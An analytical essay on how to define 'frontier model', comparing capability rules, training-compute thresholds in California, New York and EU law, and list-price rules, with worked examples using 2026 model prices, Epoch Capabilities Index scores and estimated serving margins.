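# Defining "frontier model": price per token, release lineage and the problem of model names

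## What a definition of "frontier model" has to do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining frontier model* that the term describes a position rather than a technology. A model can lose that position without changing, once newer models overtake it. Researchers use the term to choose what to study, forecasters use it in their questions, and legislators have written it into law, but they do not share a rule for how close to the most capable level a model must be.

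The GPT-6 models show why a definition is needed. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, which was the weaker model according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. A third model, GPT-6 Luna, cost a hundredth of Astra's price. A claim about how much better or cheaper "the GPT-6 generation" was than the previous one therefore has no definite meaning until someone says which model it is about. The name "GPT-6" alone doesn't identify the best model either. On OpenAI's published rate card for business customers, "GPT-6" in the chat product means Sol, while Astra is called "GPT-6 Pro". A researcher who searched the card for "GPT-6" to chart the company's best model would have charted Sol instead.

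### What a developer sells

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and developers bill by the token. The list price is the published price per million tokens. The usual shorthand puts input before output, so Astra's is $10/$50. Sometimes a third figure follows for cached input, meaning text that the system has processed in an earlier request and can reuse cheaply; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's page for programmers, gives it as $1. The charge for a request is then

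cost = (fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) / 1,000,000

with the three amounts in tokens. Suppose a request has 20,000 tokens of fresh input, 80,000 of cached input and 5,000 of output. Astra's charge is 20 cents plus 8 cents plus 25 cents, or 53 cents. Sol's is a little under 11.

The list price sets the rate per token but not how many tokens a model uses. Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they compute before they answer, and the customer pays for the extra tokens. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had Astra's November successor draw a pelican on a bicycle. The drawing cost about 12 cents at "high" effort and 89 cents at "max", at the same price per token. Effort can also change the quality of the answer, so a benchmark score strictly applies to a model at a particular setting.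 Someone who compares two models without fixing the setting may be measuring the effect of the setting rather than a difference between the models.

In pretraining, a developer runs a very large body of data through a network and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The result is a base model. Later training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, turns the base model into something people can use, and one base model can yield several products. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, write that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much computation as pretraining, and took about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Yet they cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. These figures are two years old, and the balance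 between the stages has probably shifted since. The stages still matter for definitions because a "new model" may be a new base model or an old one with new training on top, and outsiders can easily confuse the two.

Developers also sell several models at the same time. A model's tier is its place in that range (Anthropic's Claude Opus stands above Claude Sonnet, for instance). A generation is a group of models that the developer marks as one step in its series, usually with a number. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the number in the name gives the generation and that words such as Sol and Luna give tiers, which "can advance on their own cadence". A generation of this sort has no single release date. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, dates GPT-6 Astra to September 3, GPT-6 Sol to September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol to September 29,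 so Sol had moved to its next version within a week and Astra had not.

The smallest unit is the snapshot, a fixed version of a model, so customers who name a snapshot get the same model every time. Other names are aliases, which the developer can redirect to a different model. OpenAI sells access to two cybersecurity models under names that end in "latest", and it plans to redirect those names to newer models as they appear and adjust the price to match. Two people who test the same "latest" name six months apart may test different models without realizing it.

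### From a word to a test

Operationalising a term means replacing a vague word with a test that two people would apply with the same result. The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows why "most capable model" needs such a test. The week after the launch, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in *GPT‑6 Astra*. Willison reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its Intelligence Index, level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the firm's index for coding agents, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by two points. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis could reach different answers without either making a mistake, because "most capable" doesn't specify the task, whose measurement to use or the effort setting, and each filled those gaps differently.

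If we replace the phrase with "scored within three points of the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its release", Astra does not qualify, and anyone can confirm this by subtraction. Some readers may still think the index is a poor guide to what matters, but that is a different and more useful complaint because it is about a specific measure.

A useful test needs more than agreement. "A frontier model is one whose name contains the letter A" would produce perfect agreement but no useful information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the choice of definition as a compromise between "theoretical constructs" and "practical operationalizations". The construct is what people care about, here capability near the best of its time. The operationalisation is something they can measure that roughly tracks it. Most of the rules in use are what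 the report calls thresholds, which treat models differently depending on whether some quantity is above or below a fixed value. Thresholds are simple, but capability varies by degrees, so a model just under the line will hardly differ from one just over it.

A definition also can't simply rely on the developer's own use of the word. OpenAI describes Sol as "the frontier model" of its family on one version of the page *GPT-5.6 Sol*, but as "a flagship model" on another version that lists the same price. Even the first description compares Sol only with other models in its family, not with models from Anthropic or Google.

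### Different jobs, different definitions

People want a definition of "frontier model" for different purposes, so a committee could not solve the problem just by picking a test.

A definition of "frontier model" determines which models belong on a trend line, such as one of capability or price against release date. If the definition includes every release, small, cheap models pull the line down and it no longer describes the frontier. If it includes only models that beat every earlier model on the chosen measure, a line through their scores can only rise, whatever happens to the rest of the field. If a model must cost at least $10/$50 to count, the chart cannot show frontier models falling below that price. For trend lines, the selection rule should depend as little as possible on the quantity on the vertical axis.

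Forecasters also need a definition that can be applied to models that do not exist yet. A question such as "Will a frontier model pass this exam before July 2027?" needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how it is settled. Whoever applies them needs dated public evidence and as little room for judgment as possible. A somewhat crude rule is tolerable, but an ambiguous one can leave forecasters who predicted the same events arguing over who was right.

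Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, need to know which models to test before they have any results. This is a large part of Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so it can serve as a first filter, with the slower and more informative capability tests reserved for the models it selects. The filter can be broad, because testing a harmless model only takes some of the evaluators' time, whereas missing a dangerous one may have much worse consequences.

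A law has to settle who carries which duties, and companies must be able to work out in advance whether they are covered. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining, partly because other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model and the total would have to be recalculated each time. So people who agree on the purpose of a definition and on measuring compute can still disagree about which compute to count. Their choice affects which companies take on legal duties. The duties Rijo lists for large developers of frontier models in California include reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within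 24 hours if danger is imminent.

A definition that does one of these jobs well can be useless for another. A US executive order of June 2026 sets out a classified benchmarking process in which the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Secrecy may well suit the government's purpose, since developers cannot tune a model to a test they have not seen. But a forecasting question could not use this definition, because nobody outside the process could check the answer.

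The European Union's AI Act is the opposite case. It presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Rijo notes that by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that threshold, the earliest being GPT-4 from March 2023. A growing list is not a problem if the aim is to supervise every model of a certain power, but this one was already out of date as a list of frontier models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that matches the leaders today will have a sixteenth of the leaders' training compute in two years, but it will still be above any fixed threshold it has passed.

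*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that thresholds in this field differ in both what they measure and what they are for. The California report accordingly recommends starting from the purpose of a rule and choosing a quantity to fit it, and rejects using one metric for everything. That advice was meant for regulators, but it applies with little change to researchers and forecasters.

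### Five criteria and four tests

There are five serious candidates for the criterion that decides whether a model counts as a frontier model. A capability criterion admits models that score at or near the top on some chosen measure. A compute criterion admits models whose training took more than a given number of operations. A price criterion admits models that cost more than a certain amount per token, on the assumption that developers charge most for their best models. A lineage criterion is based on the chain of earlier models from which a model descends, and admits the successors of models that everyone already accepts as frontier models. A name criterion uses the number or tier word that the developer has chosen.

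Comparing definitions of "frontier model" requires standards that do not favor any of them from the start. The California report lists when a quantity first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler add how easily a company could get around it and how well it tracks risk. Both lists are for regulators, who can demand documents and would like a warning before training starts. Researchers and forecasters have no such power and usually first see a model on the day it goes on sale. I have therefore adapted the standards into four questions for them.

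One test of a definition is whether the information it relies on is public. List prices and model names are public, but training compute often isn't, so outsiders have to estimate it. A forecaster can use an estimate if the question writer specifies in advance whose estimate counts.

A definition that has to work on release day can use prices, but independent test scores may take days or weeks. A rule that uses the price or score "at release" also has to say which date it means. OpenAI previewed the GPT-5.6 models to selected partners on June 26, 2026, with prices already set, and planned to open them to everyone in the following weeks. When it cut two of those prices on July 30, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) described the models as three weeks old, but they were nearly five weeks old counting from the preview.

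*Can the developer change it at will?* Woolf records that the July cut took GPT-5.6 Luna from $1/$6 to $0.20/$1.20. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient serving, which is no reason to think that Luna had become less capable. Prices can also go up, as when OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* offered a faster mode of GPT-5.6 Sol at double the price "with no change in intelligence". A developer can conceal how much compute went into a finished snapshot, but cannot change it. Capability falls somewhere in between. Heim and Koessler warn that a company could make a model underperform on a known set of tests, which is a worry where the label brings legal duties. A company that wants the label for prestige is tempted instead to publish the benchmarks on which its model does well.

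A definition of "frontier model" has to track capability, so ranking models by its criterion should give roughly the same order as ranking them by what they can do. Compute does this imperfectly, because better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. Even a criterion based on measured capability can fail, because any benchmark tests only a few abilities and small changes in a prompt's wording can produce large changes in the answers.

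These questions are in tension because the developer mostly chooses what anyone can look up on release day, such as a price or a name. Properties the developer can't simply choose take outsiders time to measure, or require access they may never get. How much this matters depends on what the definition is for. Someone drawing a trend line in 2028 can wait for independent scores of a 2026 model, but a forecasting question that closes the morning after a release has to be resolved with the information available that day.

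## Definitions by capability and by training compute

Most published definitions of frontier AI are based on how a model's capabilities compare with those of the best models of its time, whereas legal definitions are usually based on the number of operations used to train it. A model can therefore qualify as frontier under one approach but not the other. Even capability-based definitions can produce different results when applied to real scores.

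### "Match or exceed"

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The summit also covered narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering, but excluded "sub-frontier foundation models".

If "today's" means 2023, the threshold is fixed, and any model as good as that year's GPT-4 will always count as a frontier model. That threshold would now exclude few models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 scores 126, while gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for free download in August 2025, scores 137.

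The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 used almost the same wording. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), omits "today's", so the threshold can rise as models improve, and adds "or systems", which brings in products that combine a model with tools and other software. The wording still leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced". If only the best model counts, another model qualifies only by tying with it, but if the best ten count, a model only has to match the tenth.

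This matters because the signatories promised to manage the risks of frontier AI only. One of the 16 original signatories was the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which had released Falcon 2 11B twelve days before the announcement. That model scores 109 on the ECI, while GPT-4o, the leader at the time, scores 129. The institute's best model in Epoch's table, from 2023, scores 112. On a literal reading, the commitments did not apply to any of the institute's models.

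### A year's grace

A definition can avoid this by allowing a model to trail the leader by a stated time. The Frontier Model Forum, a safety organization funded by AI companies, does so for its membership rules. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum made the definition wider than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

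Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors inspect the developers of frontier AI. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art", measured on "a broad suite of general capability benchmarks". They consider the Forum's definition similar, and say the main difference is that theirs includes systems as well as models. Other differences in wording can also change whether a particular model counts as frontier.

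GPT-5, for example, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, scores 150.0 on the ECI. On September 1, 2026, it still outscored every other model that had been out for a year (the runner-up was o3-pro, at 147.5), so it met the Forum's definition. Whether it was more than a year behind the state of the art depends on which date is used. The state of the art reached 150.0 when GPT-5 came out, almost thirteen months earlier, so GPT-5 fails if that date is used. It qualifies if the count starts when another model first passed it, which GPT-5 Pro did on October 7, 2025, less than eleven months earlier. The two dates differ because capability rises in steps, with individual releases, rather than smoothly.

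The definitions can also disagree without any dispute about dates. Suppose a company gives a model to forty partners and never releases it more widely. Fourteen months later, a competitor launches a slightly weaker model that beats everything that was on general sale a year earlier. The competitor's model meets the Forum's definition, because the partners' model was never "widely deployed". It fails the auditing definition if the state of the art includes models that few people can use. A model that is mediocre in general but unusually good at cyberattacks could also meet the Forum's definition, through the clause "or high-risk capability assessments". Brundage and colleagues accept that their auditing definition leaves such models out, and suggest that auditors might need separate thresholds for them.

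### Three rules in notation

Let S(m) be the score of model m on some chosen measure, and F(t) the highest score of any model released by date t. There are three simple rules for whether m counts as a frontier model:

- Record-setting: S(m) > F(t) for every date t before m's release.
- Time lag: S(m) ≥ F(t − d), where t is the date of the check and d is the permitted lag.
- Top k: fewer than k of the models released by date t score higher than m.

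Read strictly, "match or exceed" is the time-lag rule with d = 0, and the Forum's rule is very nearly the time-lag rule with d = 12 months. Record-setting status is permanent because it depends only on earlier models. Under the other two rules a model can stop qualifying, so anyone who uses them needs to specify whether the check applies at release or at a later date.

The table applies the rules to seven models as of September 1, 2026, the day Epoch downloaded the scores and two days before GPT-6 Astra came out.

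| Model | ECI | Set a record at release | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.86 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 157.33 | no | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.21 | no | no | yes | no |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.97 | no | no | no | no |

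The record-setting rule excludes Claude Opus 5, which was less than a point behind the leader and which most people would readily call a frontier model. It still includes GPT-5, which was twelve points behind at the time. The rule is reasonable for tracing the history of the frontier but poor for listing the frontier models available on a given day.

The time-lag rule gives a more natural list, but its length depends heavily on the lag, d. In Epoch's table, two models qualify with a lag of three months, 13 with six months and 41 with a year. Near the boundary, meaningless differences decide which models qualify. GPT-5.6 Luna misses the six-month list by a hundredth of a point, and Claude Opus 4.5 dropped off the twelve-month list in August 2026 by three hundredths.

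A fixed lag doesn't produce a group of fixed size either. The twelve-month rule gives 10 models for September 2024 and 41 two years later, partly because more companies are releasing more models. Brundage and colleagues also point out that the pace of progress changes how many systems a time-based threshold covers. Many more new models beat the previous year's best score when scores are rising quickly than when they stall.

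The top-k rule fixes the size of the group but lets one company's models crowd out another's. On September 1, OpenAI and Anthropic models had the eight highest scores. If a researcher counted only the best model from each company, the top five would also include models from Moonshot, Google and Alibaba. Moonshot's Kimi K3 would be third, more than four points behind OpenAI's best. It would count as "at the frontier" if k were five but not if k were two, and the scores provide no basis for preferring five.

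### How certain is a record?

The record-setting rule seems the most objective of the three because it needs no choice of d or k. Readers can check this using Epoch's table, which gives a 90% confidence interval for nearly every score. These are the first four record-setters in its series of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Lead over previous record |
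|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sept. 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | – |
| o1 | Dec. 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |

The bottom of o1's interval is almost three points above the top of o1-mini's, so o1 clearly held the record. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro overlaps with those of both o1 and o3, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may never have held it.

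But overlap alone does not make a record doubtful, because two 90% intervals can overlap slightly even when the evidence for a difference is fairly strong. If we treat the errors as independent and roughly bell-shaped, the chance that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than o1 is about 88%, and the chance that o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 92%. The same calculation gives only about 61% for Claude Fable 5, which took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by 0.8 points. These figures are rough, because the intervals are lopsided and the models share many benchmarks, so their errors are probably related. Epoch recalculates the whole index 500 times on resampled data, so a better check would be to count how often the newer model scores higher.

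A record also depends on which models are compared and when the data begin. Epoch keeps a separate series for models without this kind of reasoning, and GPT-4.5 set a record there although o1 had already scored five points higher. LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, has the highest score in the table up to that point, but only because the data begin in January 2023. Epoch starts its trend three weeks later with GPT-4, which it judges to be the first "genuinely frontier model" in the data, so the rule relies on a prior human judgment about what counts as frontier.

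Every capability rule inherits the limits of its benchmarks. The ECI reduces the influence of any one test, but someone who cares mainly about biology or long programming tasks may rank the same models differently. Outsiders also can't score models they can't use, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers may deploy dangerous systems only internally or give them only to selected customers. F(t) is therefore only a lower bound on the capability of the best AI in existence, though this hardly matters for a trend in what the public can buy.

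### Thresholds in law

A rule based on training compute doesn't require choosing benchmarks and can cover a model before anyone outside the company has seen it. California's law and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, both set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) and call a model above it a "frontier model". The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. *Article 51* of the act instead presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", which put it in the category of models with systemic risk.

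A model below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP also belongs in the category if technical evaluations, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art".

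The Commission seems not to have changed the threshold so far. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local companies, and that the Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported the following April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens more models would probably exceed the threshold within months. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to simplify its implementation. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on August 2 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). An unofficial copy of Article 51 from September still gave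 10^25, but unofficial copies can lag behind amendments, so the Official Journal is the better source for question writers who need the exact figure.

### Thresholds that move with the largest model

The alternative to a fixed threshold is a "frontier-connected" one, which depends on the largest training run so far. If C(m) is the compute used to train model m, and C_max(t) is the largest amount used for any model by date t, then m qualifies when

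C(m) ≥ C_max(t) / 10^w

where w is the width of the band in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. With w = 1, a model needs at least a tenth of the compute of the largest. With w = 0.5 it needs about a third, and with w = 1.5 about 3%. The band works much like a time lag. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch's estimate of four- to fivefold growth for frontier models, a model that starts level with the largest leaves the three bands after about 20, 10 and 30 months respectively.

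In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models each kind of threshold would cover up to 2028. They projected the world's total compute for AI and then divided it among models, rather than extrapolating the counts directly.

The forecast estimates growth in total compute by combining a historical rate of 6.3-fold a year with another forecaster's estimate of 3.4-fold. It gives the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1-fold. It assumes that developers will spend 40% of the total on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It divides this training compute by model size using data from 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold step up in size received roughly ten times as much training compute, so about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest single model's share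 varies in the forecast, mostly between 5% and 50%. The program then draws models at random until they have used up the compute for each size range, and repeats this 1,000 times.

The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two rows are running totals at the end of the year, and the others count only that year's new models.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
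| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order of magnitude | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 23 (11–55) |

Fixed thresholds cover more models every year, while frontier-connected thresholds, which rise with the largest training run, cover a nearly constant number. That is a strong argument for frontier-connected thresholds for anyone who wants "frontier model" to keep its meaning. A regulator may still prefer a fixed threshold, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger one.

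There is little evidence yet on how accurate the forecast is. Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain all the actual counts from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the model to data from those same years. Epoch's more recent counts allow a fairer test. Epoch counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and 33 by June 2025. At that pace, the count would have reached the low to mid forties by the end of 2025, close to the forecast's median of 45. That is encouraging for the first year, but it doesn't show whether the number will reach 165 in 2028. The counts also differ from the number of models subject to legal duties in Europe, since they include models that nobody sells there.

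### What compute misses

Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute, and an error of a factor of two can change whether a model near the threshold counts as frontier.

A more basic problem is that equal amounts of compute can produce very different models. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 25 days later, using the same base model for R1 but adding reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. The company's figures for V3 (37 billion parameters in use for each token, 14.8 trillion tokens of text) imply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a third of the European threshold of 10^25. On the ECI, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, and their intervals do not overlap. R1 was then three points behind the leader, o1, and the state of the art had passed R1's level only five weeks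 earlier. R1 would therefore have counted as a frontier model under any time-lag rule in serious use, but not under the 10^25 rule. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would have put R1 and V3 in the same category.

GPT-4 is the opposite case. It will always clear the European line, although by September 2026 it was 36 points behind the leader.

Brundage and colleagues use pretraining compute as their example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering have both become more important. Even a complete total for training leaves out the computation used in answering, which depends on the effort setting the customer chooses. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain than direct measures of capability, and more predictable for the companies covered.

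Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Heim and Koessler propose compute only as a first filter, and Kumar and Manning endorse that use. The filter doesn't have to be right about GPT-4, because a later test can show that the model is no longer remarkable. According to Bertuzzi, some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, support a formal version of this for Europe, in which a developer could rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk.

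That deals well with false alarms but less well with models like R1, which a filter at 10^25 would never select for testing. The European law partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, but someone must first notice the model by other means. Researchers and forecasters want to know which models belong to the frontier, but a filter only identifies which ones to examine. They still need scores, which means choosing a benchmark and d or k.

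## Price per token as a sign of a frontier model

Anyone can apply a price rule on release day, without benchmark scores or an estimate of training compute. The rule works only if developers charge the most for their best models.

### Three versions of the rule

The simplest rule is an absolute cut-off, under which a model counts as frontier if its list price is at least, say, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses such a cut-off to study token prices, calling a model a "flagship" if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens. The rule needs a dollar figure, a choice between input and output prices, and a date. Du's flagships include OpenAI's o3, at $10 per million input tokens. By September 24, 2026, o3 cost $8 per million output tokens, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026). That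 is less than the input price Du gives, so a rule without a date may not settle how to classify o3.

Anyone setting an absolute cut-off must also specify which of a model's prices it applies to. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on August 31, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10/$50 as standard, $11/$55 for processing only in the United States, and $5/$25 for batches of requests that can wait. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a faster mode of Claude Opus 5 at $10/$50, compared with its normal $5/$25. Unless the price type is specified, a $10/$50 cut-off would admit Opus 5 in fast mode and exclude Fable 5.1 in batch mode. A workable rule would use the standard price for worldwide processing and specify how to treat introductory offers, which Anthropic's rate card does not treat as list prices.

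The second version is relative. If P(m) is the price of model m and P_max(t) is the highest price of any model on sale at date t, then m qualifies when

P(m) ≥ f × P_max(t)

for some fraction f, such as a half. Like a frontier-connected compute threshold, this cut-off moves with the market. It needs a list of everything on sale, and old models can distort it badly. In March 2026 the most expensive of the 318 models in Du's data was OpenAI's o1-pro, at $150 per million input tokens. With f at a half, the cut-off would have been $75, or fifteen times the input price of Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's best models. The obvious repair is to compare only models released in the past year or so, which adds another number for people to argue about.

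Under the third version, each developer's most expensive tier counts as frontier. This needs no dollar figure and works for developers who price everything low. But someone has to list which developers qualify, because otherwise a small company's only model would be a frontier model. Old models are a problem here too, because Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, at $15/$75, so a literal reader would pick it over Fable 5.1.

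### From size to price

All three versions rest on roughly the same argument:

1. Larger models cost more to serve, that is, to run for customers.
2. Developers charge more for models that cost more to serve.
3. Larger models are more capable.
4. Therefore the most expensive models are the most capable.

The case for premise 1 starts with how chips process tokens. When a model reads a request, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel, and arithmetic limits their speed. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter. (Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which in many large models is only some of them.) The model writes output only a few tokens at a time, and for each step the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far, known as the KV cache. They spend most of the time waiting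 for this data, so memory traffic determines the cost of output tokens.

One outside estimate applies this to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells to a limited group of customers at the same price as Fable 5. Anthropic has not published the model's size. The estimate is based on guesses that the model has 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, and runs on Nvidia GB300 chips that rent for $3.30 an hour each.

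Processing a million input tokens then takes 2 × 1.3 trillion × 1 million = 2.6 × 10^18 operations. A chip can do 5 × 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^15 at an assumed 60% efficiency, so the work takes 0.24 chip-hours and costs about $0.79.

For output, suppose the average conversation is 500,000 tokens long. Its cache takes up 115 gigabytes, and 87 such conversations fit in a rack's memory alongside the model. Each step reads a conversation's cache plus its share of the parameters, which is another 115 gigabytes, for a total of 230 gigabytes per conversation. If a step yields three tokens per conversation on average, a million tokens need about 333,000 steps and 7.7 × 10^16 bytes. Reading that much at 70% of the chip's maximum of 8 terabytes a second takes 3.8 chip-hours and costs about $12.50.

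The same method gives a figure for Claude Opus 4.8, if we guess that it has 650 billion active parameters and runs on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. The guess depends on Opus 4.8 sharing a base model with the older Opus 4, which is uncertain. Gross margin here means the share of the price left after the cost of serving.

| Model | Guessed active parameters | Estimated cost | List price | Margin on input | Margin on output | Overall margin |
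|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.3 trillion | $0.79/$12.50 | $10/$50 | 92% | 75% | 88–89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 650 billion | $0.57/$9.00 | $5/$25 | 89% | 64% | 83–84% |

The overall margins assume that 98% of tokens are input, that 80–95% of the input is cached, and that cached input costs nothing to serve. The model sizes matter most and are the least certain, since they come from guesses about how much compute Anthropic had for training. Still, the margins stay high even if the sizes are off by a fairly large amount. Under the same assumptions, doubling the active parameters of Mythos 5 would lower its margin to about 82%, and halving them would raise it to about 92%. This makes the price rule less reliable, because models of very different sizes could be sold at $10/$50.

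### Where the argument is weak

The cost of serving a model depends on much besides its size, which is a problem for premise 1. In the estimate above, Opus 4.8 has half the active parameters of Mythos 5 but costs 72% as much per token, because it runs on different chips. Conversation length matters even more. If conversations were a tenth as long, ten times as many would fit in memory, and by the same arithmetic a million output tokens from Mythos 5 would cost about $1.25 instead of $12.50.

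Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, turn this into a small theorem. They write the resources used per output token as

W/n + K

where W is the data read to fetch the parameters, n is the number of requests that share the fetch, and K is the data read from the request's own cache. Serving n identical requests together therefore uses less than serving them one after another. But any charge that is fixed per request, whatever else the chips are doing, bills the two cases identically, so it can't match the cost in both. They put the size of the effect at one to two orders of magnitude. So "the cost of a token" from a given model is a range, and a list price is at best the developer's guess at an average over it.

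Premise 2 has some direct support. Woolf records that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at a lower price than Opus 5, it said that the new model needed less compute to serve and that the price reflected this. Costs clearly have some influence on price, but the objection is that a developer with margins of 83–89% is free to charge almost anything. On the estimate above, Anthropic could halve every price for Mythos 5 and still keep about 77% of the revenue after serving costs. The model itself would be unchanged, but its price would fall from $10/$50 to $5/$25, and it would drop out of any category with a cut-off between those prices.

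Price lists also seem to follow convention more than cost. On Anthropic's rate card, every model's output price is exactly five times its input price, from Haiku 4.5 at $1/$5 to Mythos 5.1 at $10/$50. The estimated ratio of output cost to input cost is about 16 for both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. That estimate may well be off, but it would be surprising if models of such different sizes all had the same true ratio.

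Du examines a related link, between a model's training cost and its price. Across 18 models, a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price, and training cost explained about 22% of the variation in price. The result is fragile because the sample is so small, and it is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold when the error is calculated more cautiously. Among reasoning models, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, while DeepSeek entered the market at $0.55 with R1. Du concludes that the premium for reasoning reflected market power and not cost. The comparison does show that reasoning need not be expensive, but o1 may have been a much larger model than R1, so how much of its price was profit remains unclear.

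Premise 3 is plausible for models trained at the same time by the same methods. It often fails across time because developers keep finding ways to get more out of smaller models, for instance by training them on the outputs of larger ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares Opus 5.5, priced at $4/$20, with Fable 5.1, which is only three weeks older and priced at $10/$50. Opus 5.5 scores higher on 11 of the 12 measures reported for both models.

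Even if each premise were generally true, the conclusion would be weaker than any of them. If capability and size, size and cost, and cost and price each had a correlation of 0.8, with unrelated errors, the correlation between capability and price would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

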